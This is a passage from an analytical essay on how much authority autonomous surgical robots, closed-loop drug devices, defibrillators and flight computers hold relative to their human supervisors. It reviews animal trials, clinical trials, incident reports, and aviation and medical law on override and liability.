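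The second argument concerns responsibility. Jacobs, a surgeon, argues that patients need to know who or what is operating and who will answer for a mistake. In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues favour a "doctor-in-the-loop" who supervises while the robot performs routine tasks. But supervision is a weaker safeguard than control. Yang and colleagues warn that basic surgical skills may decline as robots do more of the work, which would leave the supervising doctor like Bainbridge's industrial operators.

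The case for machine action is clearest when no human could act in time. The defibrillator fits the row of the earlier worked example in which the human cannot respond at all. In that row, a machine can make many mistakes and still do more good than harm. Radiosurgery that follows breathing also relies on a machine's speed, but a human has already made the decision. Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025), in *At the cutting edge*, argue more generally that autonomy could improve precision and reduce errors, but a robot can offer much of that precision under a surgeon's continuous control.

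Bleeding is a harder case. In *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control*, Fan, Eagleson and colleagues (2026) point out that people die of blood loss because help does not arrive in time. Their two-armed robot clears blood and seals the injured surface of a spleen, but so far only in organs outside the body. It still needs a supervisor, so it does not yet help a patient who has nobody there. It must also decide where to burn, which is a much wider choice than whether to deliver a shock.

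O'Sullivan and colleagues suggest that a robot under remote control could switch to autonomous surgery if the link to the surgeon failed. The surgeon would then be unable to correct the robot's mistakes. If surgeons would not trust the robot to finish the operation by itself while the link worked, they would have no more reason to trust it after the link failed. A more limited fallback would be easier to justify. The robot could keep pressure on a vessel, withdraw a needle or hold still, whichever the surgeon had chosen for that stage of the operation, until someone at the bedside took over.

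## Trials, experiments and incident reports on devices that act on patients

Whether a surgeon can trust a robot to continue alone depends partly on how often such robots have needed help. Researchers count that help differently, and some include only the times a human corrected the robot, leaving out approvals, keypresses and tool changes. A success rate therefore means little without a description of what the people in the room were doing.

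### Stitching bowel in pigs

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) sews two cut ends of bowel together. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe how it worked through small openings in the abdomen:

1. The robot waited for a pause in the animal's breathing, then used markers on the bowel to generate plans for the stitches.
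2. The operator chose a plan.
3. The robot placed a stitch, and an assistant cleared the loose thread.
4. The robot took new images. If the tissue had moved by more than 3 millimetres, it notified the operator to start a new plan.

The suturing robot STAR placed 86 stitches in four live pigs. When a stitch missed, the operator adjusted the robot's position and had it try again. STAR needed 29 of these adjustments, so it got about 66% of stitches right the first time. A surgeon sewing by hand in a fifth pig repositioned the needle nine times in 21 stitches, a first-time rate of 57%. With so few stitches, that difference could easily be chance. The robot took 62 minutes on average, and the surgeon took 26.

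The human did more than the 29 adjustments show. In the live pigs, the operator also fine-tuned the robot's position before the first stitch and approved the firing of the needle. On artificial bowel, where the researchers could accept more risk, STAR had needed half as many adjustments per stitch. Live animals brought swelling, gas leaks and extra tissue movement, and the largest correction was about 8 millimetres.

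All four pigs that STAR operated on survived the planned week. In later tests, two of its joins leaked at 0.12 and 0.23 psi, while the other two and the surgeon's withstood 1.2 psi, the highest pressure tested. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that STAR could match expert surgeons, but a comparison with one pig sewn by hand is too little evidence for that. They have better evidence that its stitching is consistent. On artificial bowel, the spacing of STAR's stitches varied by 26% of the average, compared with 45% for surgeons working by hand and 41% for surgeons using a da Vinci robot.

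Blake Hannaford, a surgical robotics researcher at the University of Washington, had doubts about an earlier version of STAR. He pointed out in IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robot Surgeon Bests Humans in World First* that humans had placed the markers it relied on, and that surgeons often use staplers, which join bowel in seconds.

### Gallbladder steps on organs outside the body

SRT-H, the learned policy whose upper network gives a lower one instructions in words, needs no markers. In *SRT-H*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on the clipping and cutting phase of gallbladder removal, which they divided into 17 steps. It succeeded without human intervention on all eight pig gallbladders tested, none of which it had seen in training.

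According to ZME Science, the robot corrected its own mistakes about six times per operation. The project's website, *SRT-H* (2025), has videos of it recovering after reaching to clip two tubes instead of one and after failing to grasp the gallbladder. With STAR, a human had to correct missed stitches.

*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains how the robot recovers from errors. Every three seconds, the upper network processes the latest images and predicts whether the robot needs a correction and, if so, which of 18 kinds. It correctly predicted whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but chose the right kind only 70% of the time. Some wrong choices can be corrected three seconds later, when the network runs again, provided that the first wrong movement does no lasting damage.

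The robot operated "without human intervention" except that it paused while people loaded clips and swapped tools, which is normally a nurse's job. Surgeons had also corrected it during development. One of the developers told Medical Design Briefs that the robot would announce what it intended to do, the surgeon could override it, and the corrections became training data. By the time of the tests, the robot no longer needed corrections. Nobody used the override during the eight operations, so they tested the robot's policy but not the override.

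SRT-H was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, but it moved the instruments shorter distances and more smoothly. In this comparison, the instruments only mimicked clipping and cutting, so that the robot and the surgeon could work on the same organs.

Eight successes also don't rule out a high failure rate. A robot that failed one operation in four would have a 10% chance of completing eight in a row. High reliability is harder to achieve in long operations because every step has to succeed. If each of 17 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the sequence succeeds only 84% of the time.

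Lifeboat Foundation's *Autonomous gallbladder removal*, which repeats the project's publicity, says the robot coped with "unexpected scenarios typical in real-life medical emergencies". Healthcare in Europe's *Robot performs realistic surgery without human help* describes these scenarios as a changed starting position and a dye that made the tissue look bloody. Dye changes what the camera sees, but unlike bleeding, it doesn't keep flowing, refill the space after suction or lower the patient's blood pressure. The test showed that the robot's policy tolerates tissue that looks unfamiliar, but it did not involve an emergency.

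Simulators could eventually help test these systems in emergencies, since researchers cannot stage hundreds of haemorrhages. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) tested a single-camera version of SRT-H on the real robot and in video generated by a neural network, and found almost identical success rates over nine trials. But the tasks were routine, such as applying a clip. A simulator trained mainly on operations that went well may be least accurate when something goes wrong.

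### Live animals in 2026

*From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* reports a test of a policy that controlled a robotic arm to remove the appendixes of four living, breathing rabbits. The policy completed the operation in three of them, in 15 to 34 seconds each, without the surgeon touching the instruments between the first approach and the cut. In the fourth, the safety monitor stopped the arm and the surgeon finished by hand. All four animals survived the week of observation.

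The surgeon's keypresses were important because the policy could grasp, lift and cut but relied on a human for the timing. A network built to recognise the phase of the operation from the video agreed with the surgeon only 25% of the time in the live animals. Without the keypresses, the policy might have started cutting before it had lifted the appendix.

The same project found that a policy can copy a surgeon more accurately on average and still be more dangerous. Engineers usually check how closely a policy's movements match recordings of a surgeon. The researchers instead ran 31 designs in a simulator and counted how often an instrument strained too far from its entry point. As they let training alter more of the vision network, the match with the recordings improved, but the share of runs in which this happened rose from 6% to 69%.

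*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (2026) describes humanoid robots removing gallbladders from two pigs. Surgeons controlled the robots remotely, according to UC San Diego, where the work took place, so the results provide little evidence about machine authority. The study set criteria in advance for abandoning the robot, such as an unstable animal or a poor view, and neither operation met them. Experiments with autonomous robots would be easier to judge if they set such criteria too.

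A robot can also act by itself without touching tissue. In *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance*, a robot moved the camera on its own while surgeons removed kidneys from live pigs. If the camera moves wrongly, the surgeon loses the view, which is serious during a bleed but otherwise easy to correct.

*Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested a robot that handles the thread while a surgeon sews artificial tissue. The paper counted a stitch as a failure if the robot forced the surgeon to stop or present the thread again, and the robot succeeded on 23 of 25 stitches. This measure shows whether the robot saves the surgeon work, which a count of completed tasks may miss.

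| Robot | Tested on | Result | Human help counted | Human help not counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAR | 4 live pigs | 86 stitches | 29 position adjustments | Choosing plans, approving the firing of the needle |
| SRT-H | 8 pig organs | All 17 steps on each | None | Loading clips, swapping tools |
| Appendix policy | 4 live rabbits | 3 operations completed | 1 operation finished by hand | Keypresses to set the phase |
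| Thread handler | Artificial tissue | 23 of 25 stitches | 2 interruptions of the surgeon | The sewing itself |

### First uses on patients

*Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, rates most commercial systems as having no autonomy. Bone surgery is an exception, because bone keeps its shape and surgeons can fix it in place.

On 26 July 2025, a robot made by Monogram Technologies cut the bone for a knee replacement in Ahmedabad, India. MedTech Dive reports that the company called it the first fully autonomous saw-based robotic knee replacement on a patient. The claim to be first depends on the saw, since the TSolution One already mills bone automatically. The operation was part of a trial of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. The full trial could show how often surgeons have to stop the saw and whether the implants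 sit correctly. Those results would matter more than this single operation, which shows that the robot can make the cuts in a patient.

ORTHOWORLD reports the first knee replacements with andy, a robot made by the French company Amplitude and approved in Europe in late 2025. Surgeons can cut manually, steer the robot with a joystick or let it cut automatically under supervision, so these operations did not necessarily involve automatic cutting.

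UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World's First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* reports that ten patients had surgery with Horizon Surgical Systems' Polaris robot, with no adverse events. According to *A New Era in Cataract Surgery*, from the European Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgeons (ESCRS), the robot's software identifies the tissues of the eye and guides the arms, and better models should allow more automation. Ten operations are far too few to measure safety, because a complication that affects one patient in 50 would have about an 82% chance of not occurring in any of them.

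Autonomous surgery on soft organs near large vessels will probably come later. According to *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, breathing and the nearby great vessels are likely to delay autonomous chest surgery, and hospitals will first need robots with real-time fail-safes.

### Surgeons taking over from a robot

All of these robots depend on a surgeon who can take over, but *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, a 2022 review, found that studies of surgical automation rarely assess handovers. The review distinguishes between handovers that the surgeon starts and those that the robot requests. Before the robot can request a handover, it must detect that something is wrong, and any delay in detection leaves the surgeon less time to respond.

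The available figures for takeover time come from driving. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments on automated cars, found an average of 2.72 seconds, with the averages of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The supervisor of the robot that cuts tumours out of model kidneys has about three seconds to stop it. A surgeon who took 2.72 seconds would barely stop it in time, and a slightly slower one would be too late.

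The comparison between surgeons and drivers is rough. A surgeon watching the tool should react faster than a driver who has been reading, and stopping a robot is simpler than steering a car through traffic. But a surgeon may first have to work out whether an odd movement is an error or a sensible response to the anatomy. An experiment could settle much of this by having surgeons supervise a robot that sometimes errs, with and without a warning, and recording their reaction times and mistakes. The simulated cardiac arrests tested a different skill, which was how fast teams could detach a robot.

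Human takeover can also be risky. In the rabbit experiment, an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from its entry point only while a human was controlling the robot remotely. Under the policy's control, the instruments never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres. This doesn't show that the policy was better at surgery, since the human had other tasks to do with the arms. The experiment's only failed operation also went wrong at a handover, when the surgeon passed control of an arm whose joints were in an awkward position.

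### Insulin and anaesthesia

The evidence on devices that adjust drug doses is much better, because researchers have tested them in randomised trials. These trials assign people by chance to a device or to human control, which removes most of the problems of comparing one generation of aircraft with another.

The International Diabetes Closed Loop trial, published in 2019, followed 168 people with type 1 diabetes for six months. Both groups had glucose sensors and insulin pumps, but only one group's pumps adjusted insulin automatically. That group's share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61% to 71%, while the other group's stayed at 59%. The statistically adjusted difference between the groups was about 2.6 hours a day. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low blood sugar. One person using the automatic system developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of too little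 insulin, after the pump's infusion set failed.

The automatic group contributed only about 56 person-years, so the absence of severe low blood sugar is compatible with a true rate of up to about five episodes per 100 person-years. The ketoacidosis shows the remaining danger, which is that the algorithm can order more insulin but cannot deliver it through a blocked tube, so the user has to notice the blockage and act.

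The iLet, which gives the user far fewer ways to override it, was tested in a trial published in 2022. Over 13 weeks, average HbA1c, a blood test that reflects glucose over the previous months, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% among 219 people using the iLet and stayed at 7.7% among 107 people who continued their usual treatment. There were 17.7 episodes of severe low blood sugar per 100 person-years with the iLet and 10.8 without it. Those rates correspond to only about ten and three episodes, so the difference may well be due to chance, but the trial cannot rule out a real increase. The results support giving the device control of routine dosing, but they don't show whether users would be safer if they could order a correction themselves, because no group had an iLet with that option.

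HbA1c is a good outcome for such a trial because the laboratory measures it independently of the device's sensor. Trials of closed-loop anaesthesia often lack an independent measure. In a multicentre trial that Liu and colleagues published in 2011, a computer kept a brain-activity index in its target range for 82% of the time, compared with 71% when anaesthetists adjusted the drugs. But the computer used the same index to adjust the drugs. If muscle activity distorted the reading, the computer's result would still look good, even if the patient got too much of the drug. Better evidence would come from outcomes such as low blood pressure, recovery and awareness during surgery.

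These trials mostly cover ordinary days and planned operations. They show that a machine making many small adjustments can do better than a person who has other things to do. They included too few emergencies to show what happens when the sensor fails just as the patient deteriorates.

### Defibrillators, tested in emergencies

Researchers have measured whether implanted defibrillators save lives in the emergency they exist for. No aircraft system that takes control from a pilot has comparable evidence. SCD-HeFT, an American trial published in 2005, randomly assigned 2,521 people with heart failure to a defibrillator, a heart drug or a placebo. The defibrillator reduced deaths by 23% compared with the placebo, or about seven fewer deaths per 100 patients after five years. It acted without the patient's consent at the time and without a clinician present.

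The trial counts every death, including any that the device caused, so nobody has to decide which activations saved a life. It does not show how readily a device should act. MADIT-RIT, a trial of 1,500 patients published in 2012, tested this. In one group, conventionally programmed devices began treating heart rates of 170 beats per minute or more after a couple of seconds. In a second group, the devices ignored heart rates below 200. In a third, they waited longer before treating, up to a minute for the less rapid rhythms.

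Ignoring heart rates below 200 beats per minute cut the risk of a first inappropriate treatment by 79% and deaths by 55%. Waiting longer before treating reduced inappropriate treatments by 76%. Deaths also fell in that group, but the drop could have been due to chance. Many fast rhythms are harmless or stop by themselves, and both settings leave more of these untreated. It is less clear why fewer patients died, but unnecessary treatment may damage the heart or trigger a worse rhythm. There were so few deaths that the true reduction could be well below 55%.

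As with the F-16's automatic pull-up, a machine that waits longer before acting can save more lives, but only if the delay is short compared with the time until serious harm.

### Reports of harm

Trials are usually too small to catch rare malfunctions, so regulators also collect incident reports. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016), Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues examined American reports on robotic surgery from 2000 to 2013. They found 10,624 events, including 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. The most common malfunctions included electrical arcing and broken or burnt pieces of instrument falling into the patient. In about 10% of the events, the team had to interrupt the operation to restart the robot, switch to another technique or reschedule.

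Almost all of these robots copied a surgeon's movements, so the reports are a baseline for machines with little autonomy. The category closest to a conflict over control is unintended operation of the instruments, which made up 8.6% of the reports, but this could result from a fault in the robot, a worn cable or a surgeon pressing the wrong pedal.

A death in the files was not necessarily caused by the robot, since patients also die of their illness or of complications that would have occurred in any operation. Many events are also missing from the files. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events to the US regulator, but individual surgeons generally need not, and a hospital may not recognise that a device contributed. Cooper and colleagues (2013) compared the files with court records and news stories, and found eight complications of robotic surgery that had been reported late,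 incorrectly or not at all. Their method could find only cases that had become public, so it cannot show how many others were missing.

Turning reports into a rate also requires the number of operations. Alemzadeh and colleagues estimated about 83 deaths and injuries per 100,000 procedures. The rabbit paper cites Intuitive's figure of about 3.15 million da Vinci procedures worldwide in 2025. At the earlier rate, that many operations would produce about 2,600 reported deaths and injuries a year. If hospitals reported only half of the events, the real number would be twice as large. If they then began reporting more of them, the reported rate would rise even if the robots had not become more dangerous.

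The number of incident reports per operation is the wrong measure of how a surgical robot performs in emergencies. To judge the robot's automatic stop, one would need to know how often the stop activated, how often it should have, and how often the surgeon disagreed. Incident reports may not show this, because a stop that works and harms nobody may go unreported.

The files also seldom establish who had control. The American form has a field for whether the device's operator was a health professional or a patient, but none for which mode the device was in or whether the human and the machine were giving conflicting commands. Only the written description may include those details. This gap was minor when nearly every surgical robot followed the surgeon's hands, but it is serious for robots that can cut manually, by joystick or automatically. The rabbit experiment shows that better records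 are feasible, because its logs distinguished human from policy control and recorded how far the instruments strayed under each. Hospitals could keep similar logs, as airlines keep flight recordings.

### What patients expect

*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery* describes patients' views on robots that carry out part of an operation. All participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even while the robot was operating. They also expected the surgeon to step in if necessary, which is the skill researchers have tested least. They wanted to know who would perform each part of the operation, and they worried that surgeons might rely on the robot too much.

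Opinion polls are less consistent. *Autonomous Surgical Robotics at Task and Subtask Levels* cites an older European poll in which 26% of people would be comfortable with a robot surgeon, and another in which 62% would let an AI-driven robot operate on their children if need be. The polls covered different groups and asked different questions, so the gap may have several causes. People who would refuse a robot when a surgeon is available may accept one "if need be", when the alternative is no operation.

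## What the law requires of pilots, clinicians and manufacturers

Aviation rules explicitly give the pilot final authority, yet regulators also approve airliners whose computers can block a pilot's command. Medical law has no single equivalent rule. Regulators approve devices, licensing bodies approve surgeons, and courts decide after an injury who should have prevented it.

### The pilot's final authority

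The central US rule is section 91.3 of the federal aviation regulations, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*. It makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the "final authority" over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break any of the general operating rules as far as the emergency requires, but must send the FAA a written report if asked.

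The international counterpart, *Rules of the Air* (2024) from ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, also gives the pilot in command final authority. It makes the pilot responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", so a pilot who engages an autopilot stays responsible for what it does.

These rules mainly determine whose decision prevails when people disagree. They let a captain refuse a controller's instruction in an emergency, and the Code of Federal Regulations (2014) gives airline captains full authority over the rest of the crew. None of them specifies how a manufacturer must make the controls respond. Rogers cited the pilot's legal authority as an argument against hard limits, but that conclusion goes beyond the wording of the rules.

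### How regulators approve hard limits

The FAA checks airliner designs against a general set of standards. If a design has a feature that the standards do not cover, the agency writes special conditions, which are extra requirements for that model alone. Elias (2021), in *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, a report for the US Congress, explains that the FAA now relies more on special conditions because of changes in cockpit automation. In 2006, the FAA wrote many special conditions for the Airbus A380, with separate ones for load factor, speed, pitch and roll, and angle of attack.

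The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) on load factor for the Airbus A350 address the conflict between automatic limits and the pilot's authority most directly. They describe a system that keeps the pilot from exceeding the load factor limit "inadvertently or intentionally". The FAA acknowledged that some pilots were used to having extra manoeuvring capacity for extreme emergencies, but it found "no regulatory or safety reason" to prevent the design. It suggested that pilots might feel freer to use full stick if they knew the computers would protect the structure. The FAA received no comments on the proposal, although pilots and manufacturers had argued about hard limits for years.

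The conditions require the computers to let the pilot reach at least 2.5 g with the flaps retracted, or 2.25 g above the maximum operating speed, and at least 2 g with the flaps extended. A manufacturer may therefore stop the pilot from exceeding 2.5 g, but may not set the limit at 1.8 g to make the ride smoother or the wings lighter.

A companion set, also titled *Special Conditions* (FAA, 2014), covers all the A350's protections together. Each protection must take effect smoothly and leave the pilot able to change the aircraft's path, speed and attitude as needed. A failure, including a sensor failure, must not tighten a limit so far that the pilot can no longer manoeuvre safely. The crew must get an alert if a failure changes the limits, unless the manufacturer has shown that failure to be "extremely improbable".

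These words describe the danger the Lufthansa A321 faced two months later, when two frozen sensors made its computers push the nose down. But special conditions for the A350 do not apply to the A321, whose basic design dates from the 1980s. For older aircraft, regulators have to order changes after a fault appears, as they did with the blocked probes.

The FAA's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) explains that a failure that could destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which means it must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Some manufacturers use a finer scale, on which a hazardous failure, one step less serious, may occur up to once in ten million hours. The false data on Qantas 72 caused a pitch-down once in 28 million hours. That rate would be allowed if a regulator classed the event as hazardous, even though it injured more than a hundred people.

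For the A321XLR, a long-range version of the A321, the FAA requires a hard limit rather than just permitting one. Its *Special Conditions* (2024) require that a pilot's manoeuvres cannot stall the aircraft, even though the pilot is legally the final authority over it. In return, Airbus does not have to provide a stall warning in normal operation. If the protection fails in a way that Airbus cannot show to be extremely improbable, the aircraft must give a conventional stall warning.

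### Autopilots must give way

The rules for autopilots are much closer to Rogers's position. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight guidance system* requires a quick-disconnect control on each control wheel or its equivalent. The autopilot "may not create a potential hazard" when the crew applies force to the controls to override it. Pilots must be able to see which mode is active, and the position of a switch is not an adequate indication.

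The override requirement is fairly recent. AIN's *FAA issues revised autopilot standards* (2006) reports that the revision brought FAA rules closer to what the NTSB had advocated and what European regulators already used. The revision came 12 years after the Nagoya accident, in which the crew had a disconnect button but pushed against the autopilots, putting the aircraft badly out of trim.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot system* (2010), a standard for small aircraft that the FAA has since rewritten, required only that pilots could quickly disengage the autopilot or that a single pilot could overpower it. The Nagoya autopilots would have satisfied a rule worded this way. For large helicopters, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Automatic pilot and flight guidance system* (2024) requires that one pilot can overpower the autopilot.

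There is a reasonable case for treating autopilots and envelope protection differently. An autopilot follows a path that someone selected, perhaps by mistake, and a pilot would naturally reject that path by pushing on the controls. Envelope protection lets the pilot choose the path until the aircraft reaches a boundary.

MCAS on the 737 MAX did not fit neatly into either category. It moved the stabiliser by itself, like an autopilot, but worked only when a pilot was flying by hand. The closest standard, for systems that improve an aircraft's stability, lets the designer provide either a way to switch off a faulty system or a way to overcome it with normal control movements. Switches alone can therefore satisfy the standard, even if pulling on the column does not stop the system.

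### The American reform after the 737 MAX

In 2018, Congress told the FAA to speed up certification and make full use of its power to delegate the work to manufacturers. After the two MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The act repealed two of the 2018 provisions, according to Elias, and made it unlawful for a manufacturer to put undue pressure on employees who certify designs on the FAA's behalf.

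The U.S. Code's *Pilot training requirements* bars the FAA from certifying a new or amended airliner design unless the manufacturer has made realistic assumptions about pilots' response times in abnormal conditions. These assumptions must rest on tests, analysis or other technical validation and take account of scientific consensus on human performance. This requirement addresses Boeing's mistaken assumption that a pilot would recognise and correct a false MCAS activation within seconds. It takes effect only after the FAA issues the regulations that the Act calls for.

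The Act also required new airliner designs to have an alerting system that distinguishes warnings from less urgent messages and helps the crew decide what to do first. Congress later let the last versions of the 737 MAX keep their older system, provided that Boeing adds a further source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to silence a false stall warning. Airlines must fit both to aircraft already in service within three years after the FAA certifies the 737-10, the largest MAX.

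The Act also requires disclosure. Under the rule that the FAA proposed in January 2024 to carry out this requirement, manufacturers would have to describe any system that can affect the flight path or airspeed "without being commanded by the flightcrew". They would also have to disclose any poor handling quality that the aircraft would have without corrective software. MCAS was essentially software of this kind. Manufacturers would have to report later design changes too, which matters because Boeing made MCAS much stronger after its original design.

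The FAA expected the proposal to cost very little because manufacturers already submit much of this information. It would mainly make them identify the critical parts explicitly. An honest manufacturer that misjudges how pilots will react could comply fully and still build a dangerous system, so the provision on response times probably matters more.

### When a conscious pilot leaves an emergency system on

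When the King Air crew lost cabin pressure and let Autoland finish the flight, the pilot in command remained legally responsible for it under section 91.3. The FAA can review the decision to leave the system engaged like any other, by asking whether a careful pilot with the crew's information would have made it.

The flight manual restricts Autoland to pilot incapacitation, and US rules require pilots to respect the manual's limitations, which makes the crew's position harder to defend. The emergency exception can excuse departing from that rule, but only as far as the emergency requires. The crew could argue that automatic flight was the safest choice in icing cloud with an unexplained failure. The FAA could reply that two conscious pilots with working controls did not need it, at least once the aircraft had reached breathable air.

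If Autoland had crashed the aircraft, anyone injured could have sued Garmin for defective design, and Garmin would presumably have argued that the crew used the system outside its approved purpose. US law generally bars claims against makers of small aircraft after 18 years, but a new component starts its own 18-year period. A King Air's age would therefore not protect the maker of a recently installed Autoland.

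If both pilots had been unconscious, there would have been no pilot decision to judge, and attention would have shifted to Autoland's design, the cause of the pressure loss and the aircraft's maintenance.

### European proposals on AI in aircraft

In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed standards for machine learning in aviation. They cover systems that assist people or work in a team with them. EASA postponed standards for systems that make decisions on their own. The proposal would not affect the A320's angle-of-attack limit, because that limit follows fixed rules that engineers wrote.

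The European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence passed in 2024, mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law. The EU must take the Act's human oversight requirement into account when it writes new aviation rules on AI, but the requirement does not apply to aircraft directly. The Act as passed will apply directly to medical devices, but it does not yet.

### How American regulators assess medical devices

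Most surgical robots in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The new device must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Clearance often requires no clinical trial, which helps explain why Lee and colleagues found clinical test data for only 19 of 49 robots.

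A robot that chose its own next cut would be hard to clear this way, because its maker would struggle to find an equivalent device. It would probably need one of two more demanding reviews. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. Premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices, such as implanted defibrillators, and usually requires clinical trials. The FDA and an ethics board normally have to approve a trial of a high-risk device on patients before it starts.

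Retraining the neural network that controls a robot can change how the robot behaves, and a significant change normally needs a new regulatory submission. Since late 2022, however, manufacturers have been able to get advance approval for a plan that sets out which changes they will make and how they will test them.

In September 2023, the FDA published guidance on devices that measure a patient and adjust treatment automatically. It asks manufacturers to consider what the device will do if a sensor fails, how it will fall back to a safer mode and how it will return control to a clinician. It also asks them to account in the design for the risk that a supervising clinician will trust the device too much, lose track of the patient's condition or lose practice at treating patients by hand, much as Bainbridge predicted for industrial operators.

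The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer can use another method that meets the underlying legal requirements. In practice, a company that ignored it would have to explain why. The guidance does not set a maximum handover time, which would be difficult for devices as different as an insulin pump and an anaesthesia machine.

The 2019 international standard IEC 80601-2-77 covers the basic safety and essential performance of surgical robots. The separate technical report that describes autonomy by who generates, selects, executes and monitors an action only gives guidance. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues point out that surgery has no universal standard for levels of autonomy like the SAE scale for cars, so a robot's level is not enough for a manufacturer to prove it safe or for a regulator to refuse it.

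### Human oversight in European law

In the EU, a medical device needs a CE mark, which indicates that it meets the legal requirements for safety and performance. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent body must check at least part of the evidence. The EU's device regulation assigns the highest risk class to devices whose own diagnosis largely determines how they treat the patient, such as closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators.

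The AI Act adds requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need an independent check. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
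- ignore, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, which brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last requirement is more demanding than it looks, because a surgical robot that freezes can injure the patient. A manufacturer would have to show what counts as a safe halt at each stage of the operation. Article 14 does not expressly require evidence that a typical surgeon can press the button in time. The American aviation law of 2020 is more precise on this point.

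As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of surgical robots. The AI Act gave manufacturers until August 2027 to comply for AI in medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending that deadline to August 2028. A month later, it also proposed moving medical devices to the group of products, such as aircraft, for which the Act's requirements apply only through the sector's own rules. Until the requirements apply, either directly or through those rules, a surgical robot has to satisfy the device regulation, which requires manufacturers to reduce risks but contains no general right to override a machine.

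The Act's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only carry out rules written by people. An implanted defibrillator that counts heartbeats and applies fixed thresholds would probably be excluded, although it acts without a clinician. The device regulation still puts it in the highest risk class. The amount of human oversight that European law requires thus depends on how engineers wrote the software as well as on what the device can do to a patient.

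### No outright ban on autonomous surgery

Neither US federal device law nor the EU's device regulation explicitly forbids autonomous surgery. Both require the manufacturer to provide evidence that the device is safe and works for its intended use. The FDA has cleared robots that cut bone or harvest hair follicles according to an approved plan, and it could in principle approve one that performs surgery by itself.

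Other laws make it much harder to carry out an operation without any human. Medical licensing laws were not written with robots in mind, but they reserve surgery for qualified people, so a hospital that let a robot operate with nobody in charge would risk breaking them. It would also have trouble showing that it had taken reasonable care. Once Article 14 applies to a device, an AI system that nobody could interrupt would be hard to reconcile with that article. The law therefore leaves scope for a robot to perform a whole operation under supervision, but little scope for it to do so alone.

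### A stop button pressed two seconds late

Suppose a robot is cutting tissue under a surgeon's supervision. Its tool leaves the planned path 6 millimetres from an artery and moves towards it at 2 millimetres per second. It reaches the artery after three seconds, but the surgeon presses stop only after five, and the patient bleeds.

In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that the surgeon fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague, and that this caused the injury. A court would ask when the error became visible. If the tool was obviously off course from the start, the surgeon had three seconds, and experts might agree that an attentive supervisor would have stopped it. If the movement looked normal for the first two seconds, the surgeon had only one second to recognise the danger and react. Few people could do that, so a late reaction would not prove carelessness.

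The surgeon may have made the real mistake earlier, for example by choosing the robot for a patient with unusual anatomy or by looking away to talk to a nurse. A log of the robot's movements and the surgeon's commands would help a court far more than anyone's memory of an event that lasted five seconds.

The hospital must also check that surgeons are competent to use the robot, provide enough trained staff and maintain the equipment, and as an employer it may have to pay for a surgeon's negligence. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), a case about a da Vinci operation, the Supreme Court of Washington State held that the manufacturer had to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon about the robot's dangers. A hospital with that information has to act on it, for instance by requiring more supervised practice. If it had asked the surgeon in this example to supervise two robots at once,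 it would have a weak legal defence.

In a claim against the manufacturer, the patient can argue in many American states that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the injury. The obvious alternative here is a slower tool. At 1 millimetre per second, it would have taken six seconds to reach the artery, so the surgeon's stop after five seconds would have come in time. The manufacturer could reply that cutting at half the speed would keep every patient under anaesthetic for longer. The patient might then suggest slowing the tool only near large vessels.

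How a device reached the American market also affects such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval protects a manufacturer from most state-law claims about a device's safety. 510(k) clearance generally gives no such protection. So a patient injured by a cleared robot can usually challenge its design, but a patient whose approved defibrillator delivers a needless shock usually cannot, unless the manufacturer departed from what the FDA had approved.

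The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Robots sold earlier remain under the 1985 rules. Both make the manufacturer liable for a defective product without proof of fault, but the new directive explicitly counts software as a product. It also lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose evidence such as the robot's logs, and presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

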